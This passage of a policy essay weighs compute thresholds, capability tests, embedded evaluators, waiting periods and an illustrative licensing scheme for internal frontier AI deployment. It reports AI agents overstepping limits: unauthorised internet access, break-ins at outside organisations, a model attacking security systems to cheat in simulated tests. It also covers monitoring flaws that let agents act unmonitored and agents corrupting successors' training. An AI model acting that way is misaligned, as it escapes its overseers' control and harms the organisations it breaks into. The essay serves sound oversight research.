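But the amount of computation used to train a model is only loosely related to how dangerous it is. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, points out that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than earlier models needed. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation, which can give it abilities that would have taken much more computation to learn directly. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year (an illustrative rate). An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations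 today would take less than 10²⁵ in three and a half years, and models that had it could fall below both thresholds.

Regulators can set different limits for ricin and botulinum neurotoxin because toxicologists know how potent each one is. A computation threshold, by contrast, is the same for every model, whether the model has learned to attack computers or translate poetry.

### What OpenAI's framework requires, and when

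Capability tests come closer to measuring danger. OpenAI's framework tracks three areas in which a model could contribute to severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's definition of catastrophic risk uses much lower thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it could create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

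| Area | Duties at High | Duties at Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external deployment | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |
| Cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" | The same |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls | The same |

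The framework therefore uses capability to decide which models need extra protection, and setting to decide when some of that protection must be in place. At the High capability level, safeguards against misuse can wait until external deployment. At the Critical level, the developer needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

The row on self-improvement matters most for internal use, yet High capability in that area requires only security controls. Signs of Critical capability include a superhuman research agent, or a model that causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI describes the second as a lagging indicator, and if a company relied on it, the acceleration would have gone on for months before the strictest duties applied.

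The framework also leaves OpenAI considerable discretion. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but leadership can reject its advice. OpenAI can also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and remain more protective than the competitor. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critical newsletter ailabwatch welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal deployment but said the policy wasn't much of a commitment because it was too vague about how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

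### How the Critical threshold worked for Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), making Astra the first model at that level. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

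OpenAI could run these tests only once Astra existed. Models of its class were already using a lot of OpenAI's computing power when the company tightened its controls in August. A threshold that relies on testing therefore can't protect anyone after a model acquires a capability but before its developer finds out.

OpenAI also took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out that Astra was Critical to confirming that it was. Its framework commits it to halting development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some Astra training and evaluation continued during August in environments that met the new security requirements, while many other workloads stayed paused. This was arguably consistent with the framework, since OpenAI hadn't yet confirmed that Astra was Critical.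 But a law would have to specify what a developer must do while the classification is uncertain. The EU's contained-use directive would require the stricter precautions during that time.

A bigger problem is that the threshold was too high to cover the incident that had just happened. Astra was not involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. The two models that were involved had no Critical designation, so the framework's strictest duties during development didn't apply to them. The High-level duty to protect against misalignment covers large-scale internal deployment, which might not include a cyber evaluation.

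OpenAI has since adopted rules that combine capability with affordances. It now requires automated monitoring for all reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model has tools. By November OpenAI was monitoring every internal deployment that used tools and had concluded that frontier training should run without live internet access.

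OpenAI also wants some precautions to apply before a test result is available. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, regardless of how the model later scores. OpenAI concedes that such documents can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

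### Google, Meta and Anthropic

In September 2025, Google DeepMind took a similar approach to OpenAI's by extending its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that cross its thresholds for accelerating AI research. Capability determines which models are covered, and the scale of internal use determines when the review is due. Like California's "extensively", "large-scale" is hard to measure.

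Meta's 2026 framework defines internally deployed models as those "exclusively available to Meta personnel", as Pistillo quotes it. This definition depends on who has access rather than what the model can do. It also leaves unclear whether contractors count as personnel, which would matter a great deal for an arrangement like Anthropic's with its 50,000 outside raters.

Anthropic's earlier threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. OpenAI's High threshold is the ability to help as much as giving every researcher a mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Two companies could therefore test the same model and reach different conclusions about whether it needed extra safeguards. If a law let each developer choose its own threshold, the difference between thresholds could also determine which legal duties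 applied.

### What a test can miss

A test result depends partly on how hard the testers try. OpenAI's policy is to test versions of its models that rarely refuse, at their highest settings and with the best available supporting software, but it still treats the result as a lower bound. Pistillo notes that in 2025 Anthropic thought it plausible that models with highly effective supporting software might not be far from its research threshold. A model can therefore cross a threshold without any change in its weights.

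The number of attempts allowed can also change the result. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a test system on each try, and the tries are independent. Its chance of succeeding at least once is about 40% in ten tries and over 99% in a hundred. Testers who allow one attempt would probably rate the model as weak, even though a developer with enough computing power to run a hundred copies could almost certainly use it to break in. A legal threshold should therefore specify how many attempts, which tools and how much computing power testers must allow.

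Capability tests become less useful over time. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known software flaws into working attacks, but a perfect score shows only that the model reached the top of the scale. OpenAI also feared that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a replacement from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. With so few flaws, success on one more can raise the score by five percentage points, so a single lucky result could decide whether a model crosses a legal cutoff.

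Lists of dangerous things also go out of date. The SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing in 2004, but American laboratories that held it didn't have to notify the authorities under the select agent rules until December 2012. That eight-year delay was long for a virus, and it would be far too long for AI, which changes faster. OpenAI, for example, replaced one of its tests within a single summer.

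A model's test result may also reveal little about the larger setup it is part of. Kwon and Casper warn that connected AI systems can behave in ways that none of them would alone. They argue that when a system can call on other systems, change the code they depend on and start training runs, no single checkpoint captures the combined risk.

Capability tests are still useful, because a test that finds a dangerous ability is good evidence that the ability exists. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, so regulators could impose duties based on a high score but be slower to remove them after a low one.

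### Who runs the tests

OpenAI decides which scores indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold, and its advisory group interprets the results. It can also commission deeper studies when the first tests are inconclusive. A developer under commercial pressure has reasons to choose an easy test, stop testing early or interpret a borderline result generously. A legal duty that began only after a positive result would strengthen those incentives.

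OpenAI has begun to let outsiders examine more of this work. On 16 November 2026, it announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the assessment, the four organisations can see checkpoints (saved versions of a model during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo will look for evidence that models have secretly worked against their developers during training, testing or internal use.

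These assessments address a weakness in rules triggered by release, because they cover unreleased models. But they are temporary and OpenAI agreed their terms. Apollo has six people working for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from employee discussions only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

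An assessor with legal powers could choose its own tests and order more when a result looked doubtful. It would still need the developer's help, because few outsiders know how to get the best performance from a model that only the developer has used.

### Strict duties and safety research

A rule based only on capability would impose the same duties on a safety team that studies a model on an isolated machine as on a department that uses it to write production code.

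OpenAI reports that its new security standards caused great expense and delays to frontier research. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If researchers had a fixed computing budget and all their work needed monitoring at that rate, they could do about 17% less of it, since every 100 units of computing for research would require another 20 for monitoring. The company moved safety and alignment projects to the approved environments first, which reduced the burden on them. A regulator could likewise process applications for safety research sooner without exempting it from security requirements.

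Regulators could also offer relief modeled on the select agent rule for weakened strains. A developer that had removed a dangerous ability from a model could apply to exclude the model, and the duties would return if anyone restored the ability. Refusal training wouldn't normally qualify, because developers can produce a helpful-only version of the same model. Proving that an ability has been removed may be as hard as proving that the model never had it.

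### The same capability with different permissions

Suppose a company has one model that can break into 80% of the servers it attacks. The numbers are invented, and the model's capability is the same in each row.

| Where the model runs | Servers it can reach | Expected break-ins if it attacks them all |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated test computer | 0 | 0 |
| Coding agent with limited permissions | 10 | 8 |
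| Research agent with broad credentials | 1,000 | 800 |

A capability test would put all three in the same class, although an attack by the research agent could do a hundred times as much damage as one by the coding agent. Kwon and Casper likewise point out that internal and external versions can present very different risks even when the underlying model is identical.

A less capable model can also be dangerous if it has enough access. The Claude models that entered three outside organisations' systems did so through basic weaknesses, and a high threshold for cyber capability might not cover a model that can do that.

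A model's inclination to attack matters too, and it doesn't always rise with skill, so a ranking by capability can differ from a ranking by behaviour. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking nearby security systems. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra, the more capable attacker, never tried. The results come from OpenAI's own simulation, designed after the Hugging Face incident, so they don't establish how Astra would behave elsewhere.

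### What capability can decide

Capability alone is a sound basis for duties to protect a model's weights. A thief who copies a model gets the same abilities whether the company used it for product development or safety research, so the company should secure it to the same standard either way. Capability is also enough to decide whether a government should know that a model exists and whether someone independent should test it. Because tests come late, regulators can impose these duties provisionally when a model passes a computation threshold, then increase them based on test results.

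Capability can't determine how closely a company should monitor a system, which permissions to withhold or whether people must approve its actions, because those decisions depend on what the system can reach and what staff use it for. If the law ignored access and use, it would have to treat every copy either like the research agent, which would burden harmless experiments, or like the one on the isolated test computer, which would leave the research agent almost uncontrolled.

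The select agent rules also allow for this distinction. An organisation that possesses a listed agent must register, but it must then design its security and biosafety plans around the agent's risk "given its intended use".

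## What would a contained-use regime for AI require?

A contained-use regime for AI would have to treat the same model differently depending on how it is used. The EU directive on contained use does this for micro-organisms by classifying each activity, and most of its parts have an equivalent in AI. The following scheme only illustrates how those parts might fit together. It doesn't come from any bill or published proposal, and its waiting times are invented.

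### An illustrative scheme in seven parts

| Part | Who decides | Evidence they need |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model exists | The statute, through a computation threshold | Training plan and records of the chips used |
| Hazard class of the model | Developer proposes, regulator confirms | Capability tests, with outside assessors repeating the important ones |
| Safeguards for each use | Regulator sets the minimum, developer designs the rest | List of the system's affordances and tests of the barrier |
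| Consent for the highest class of use | Regulator | Full risk assessment, attempts to get round the monitoring, shutdown plan |
| Notice of changes | Regulator defines which changes count | Comparison with the version last assessed |
| Inspection | Regulator, or inspectors it appoints | Logs that the AI system can't alter, interviews with staff |
| Report of failures | Developer, applying a fixed definition | Record of what the system reached and how |

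The notice would identify the model as well as the company, whereas New York's register identifies only the company. A company that trains 50 exploratory versions a year could file one notice for the whole family and add a line for each version.

The hazard class would describe what the model could do with any tools its developer might give it, and would determine how well the developer must protect the weights. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that merely storing a powerful model's weights could create an unacceptable risk of theft, so the duty to protect them should apply before anyone uses the model. Training computation would set a provisional class. Until test results were available, the developer would have to apply the strictest plausible class, so it would gain nothing by postponing the tests.

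Safeguards would depend on both the hazard class and the system's affordances. A list of permissions shows what a system is supposed to reach, but the regulator also needs evidence that the barrier holds against the model. The developer could test this by instructing the model to break out of a copy of the barrier and recording how far it gets. The developer would need to repeat the test for each new model, even if the barrier held against the previous one.

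The biological directive has no provisions for useful outputs, and an AI version would need them. For each use, the developer would have to specify who checks the system's code and research advice, and what happens to any unchecked output.

Drug trials are a precedent for overseeing a product before it reaches the market. Kwon and Casper point out that pharmaceutical companies must submit detailed trial protocols and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, when people know least about the risks. The comparison is imperfect because a drug stays the same throughout a trial, whereas an internal AI system may change every week. Consent for an AI system would therefore have to specify its permissions and computing budget, and lapse if the developer exceeded them.

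Annual inspections would not be enough. Kwon and Casper suggest that companies could keep auditable records of modifications, evaluations and incidents, give regulators periodic access, and run automated monitoring tools alongside the system.

The duty to report failures would cover any case in which a system reached something outside its permissions, even if nobody was hurt. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report its agents' unauthorised internet access in late May 2026, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Such a low threshold could overwhelm the regulator with trivial reports. To avoid this, the regulator could accept a monthly count of blocked attempts and require immediate reports only of successful ones.

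### One model, three uses

Suppose a company's newest model finds and exploits software flaws better than any public model. It falls into the highest hazard class, so the company must protect every copy of the weights to the same standard. The company wants to use the model in three ways.

| Use | What the system can reach | Class of use | Before work begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline interpretability research | One isolated machine | 1 | Add the project to the notice; start at once |
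| Company-wide coding assistant | Private code, with people approving changes | 2 | Notify; wait 30 days in case the regulator objects |
| Agents that launch training runs | Code, computing clusters and the next model's training | 3 | Obtain written consent |

The interpretability researchers work on a machine with no network connection, and the model has no tools. Their use of the model falls into the lowest class even though it is dangerous. An inspector could confirm the isolation by examining the machine. If the researchers later let the model run its own experiments on the company's servers, the use would move up a class.

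The coding assistant proposes changes, but people decide whether to merge them, and it can't edit its own permissions or the software that monitors it. The company would have to show that staff actually review the changes, which can take a lot of staff time. If each engineer received ten proposed changes a day and spent ten minutes checking each one, review would take 100 minutes a day. A company that stopped reviewing to save time would have to notify the regulator, because code would then enter its systems without anyone's approval.

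Agents that launch training runs commit computing power to a future model and influence what it learns. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies often use new models for AI research before releasing them. Without a consent requirement, launching training runs could be one of a frontier model's first uses. The regulator would want to know how large a run the agents could start, whether they could alter the training data, and who could stop them. Someone other than the agents would have to test the new model, since agents that had corrupted its training could also distort the tests. Consent might allow runs up to a certain size and require a named person to approve larger ones.

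The regulator would have less evidence than a drug regulator has, because AI developers can't yet document the safety of frontier training as rigorously as drug companies document the safety of drugs.

### What should make the duties begin?

Kwon and Casper describe a function-based trigger, with duties beginning when a system does consequential work that the company relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. A developer couldn't avoid these duties by calling the work research. But regulators would depend on the developer to report what the system does, and they couldn't easily verify those reports.

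*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) applies this idea to AI agents that do AI research. It sets out two thresholds, each with its own recommendations and measurable indicators. It warns that competition may push companies to delegate most of their software research to agents, so a company could pass from one threshold to the next without much deliberation.

Kwon and Casper also consider a more mechanical alternative, a limit on cumulative inference compute, which is the total computation a company uses to run a model. They think this would be harder to game. It would also limit how long thieves had to target a valuable model before the company's security duties began. However, they accept that it may not track risk.

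A limit on the total operations used to run a model would apply to a busy email assistant long before it applied to a small team's agent that launches training runs. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so a model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10²¹ operations to process 10 billion tokens. If the limit were 10²³ operations, an email assistant that processes 10 billion tokens a day would reach it in about 50 days, while an agent that processes 100 million tokens a day would take almost 14 years.

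A law could also regulate the company instead of the model, which would avoid the need to decide when the company had deployed a particular model. Company-wide rules suit security, channels for staff to report problems, and how managers approve risky work, because these affect every model. But such rules can't determine which permissions a particular agent should have. The federal FRONTIER Act would mix the two approaches by selecting companies partly by size and covering their decisions about individual models.

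Stix and colleagues address their recommendations to companies rather than legislators, and want them to combine several imperfect safeguards so that one catches what another misses. Before using a system internally, a company would test it for scheming and give selected staff and government agencies a system card, which describes the system's capabilities, tests and safeguards. A dedicated team and a board would supervise internal deployment, and the company would prepare emergency plans with governments.

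These recommendations cover much of the illustrative scheme, but the company would still give itself permission. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer energy resources and better security in exchange for information about internal systems. That might persuade some companies to take part, but it wouldn't persuade a company that didn't want the help.

### How long should a new model wait?

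Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Safety work is exempt. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the waiting period on 30 November and said it could grow over time.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan, reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would keep the cycle of models building models from accelerating out of control and give people time to study each model before it helps build the next.

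Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the two-month average lead that METR estimated for internal models, so a typical model could still work on its successor for over six weeks before its public release. With a 60-day wait, research use and public release would begin at about the same time. A 90-day wait would give outsiders about a month to study the model before research use began, if the company didn't also delay the release.

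Fourteen days is also short for testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's Code of Practice, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. Fourteen days include ten business days. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before the model's release in August 2025, and METR's evaluation took three weeks.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls Anthropic's offer wholly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement takes off. The waits would total 84 days at 14 days each, or roughly 12 to 18 months at 60 to 90 days each.

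The real delay would be shorter, because staff could keep using the previous model. If a new model makes research 20% faster, staff lose the equivalent of 12 days of work at the old pace during a 60-day wait. If it doubles the pace, they lose 60 days of work. A waiting period would therefore slow research most when a new model is a large improvement, which is also when people would most need time to study it.

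A legal waiting period would need a clear start date, since developers often keep training a model after it becomes useful. The period could start when the developer registers a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them. The law would still have to specify how much further training restarts the period.

Delaying only a model's public release could increase the risks. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that a misaligned model doing AI research could shape its successors long before anyone outside the company had seen it. The first version of Mythos went into internal use on 24 February 2026 and was still unreleased four months later. The post recommends against delaying release unless the developer also slows development and internal use. It says it would be better for companies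 to release models that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using them for that research.

This would reverse the usual order, and the post acknowledges that it has drawbacks. Competitors could use a released model in their own research or train models on its answers, and delaying a release probably reduces misuse in the short term. The misuse objection is strong for a model as good at finding vulnerabilities as Mythos Preview. A wait that applies only to research on successors avoids this problem, because it doesn't force the developer to release a dangerous model.

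### Are the embedded evaluators in place?

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would give outside researchers "employee level" access. By the end of November, Anthropic had a team in place with close to that level of access, while OpenAI had only a narrower pilot.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR can publish without prior approval, but Anthropic can redact certain categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture.

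METR can also explain publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removals, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. No other evaluator has this level of access. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. Even under METR's terms, Anthropic heavily redacted the November report.

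OpenAI began with a small trial from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that stayed on the premises. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a flaw that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they haven't verified this. The trial is good evidence that outsiders with deep access can find faults the company has missed.

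OpenAI's 16 November agreements with four organisations fall short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

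Thezvi notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under September's White House accord, without mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. The accord, which Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed, calls for outside auditors or evaluators but doesn't appear to require companies to embed them.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work, so readers will be able to judge how much it could have missed. An evaluator can report a problem, but a regulator in the illustrative scheme could also refuse consent.

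### Objections and costs

AI companies worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to rivals, CNA reports. OpenAI's summer trial shows one way to reduce that risk, but it limited what the public could learn. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted. A regulator could receive the full report in confidence. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that this takes secure facilities and qualified staff, but note that banking, nuclear and pharmaceutical regulators already handle confidential material.

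Finding the staff may be harder. A single science adviser reviews California's summaries of internal risk. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that even six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. Anthropic compares its arrangement with the researchers to bank supervision, but Krell notes that large banks get teams of resident examiners. METR is already working at Anthropic and OpenAI, so a new regulator might have to recruit from the same small pool. Grading would let the regulator spend most of its time on the few uses that need consent.

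Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, has a more basic objection to Amodei's plan. He argues that Amodei doesn't explain how to keep the regulator in check, and that large companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules. Any agency that can refuse consent runs this risk. Fixed deadlines, published reasons and a right of appeal would limit its discretion, but they wouldn't make an application cheap for a small company.

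Delays could also hold up defensive work, such as finding flaws in widely used software before attackers do. Anthropic's exemption for safety work partly addresses this, but finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. The illustrative scheme could give defensive projects faster decisions in return for tighter permissions, such as access only to copies of the software under test.

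Foreign competition is the hardest objection to a long waiting period. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day wait equals a quarter to a half of that lead. The actual loss would usually be smaller because researchers could keep using the older model, but it would recur with every model generation. Companies also face rivals at home. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

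Security requirements are easier to defend on competitive grounds. Kwon and Casper warn that foreign governments may treat internal models as high-priority intelligence targets. A rival would gain far more from stealing the weights than from catching up by a few weeks.

A contained-use regime won't work if companies can file false reports undetected. The penalties Kwon and Casper list are fines scaled to revenue, restrictions on release until a company proves that its internal use complies, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems. Restricting release would put pressure on a company that sells models, but not on one that keeps all its models for internal use. Every penalty also depends on detecting the violation, so they consider whistleblower protection essential. The Illinois audits will test whether companies followed their procedures, and logs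 that the AI system can't alter would let an inspector compare a report with what happened.

Checking foreign laboratories is harder still. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of states that need to verify that others deploy powerful models widely only after evaluating the risks. Wide deployment at least leaves public traces, but to check whether a foreign laboratory was observing a 60-day wait, a government would need access to the laboratory's computing records or other evidence of what its chips were doing.
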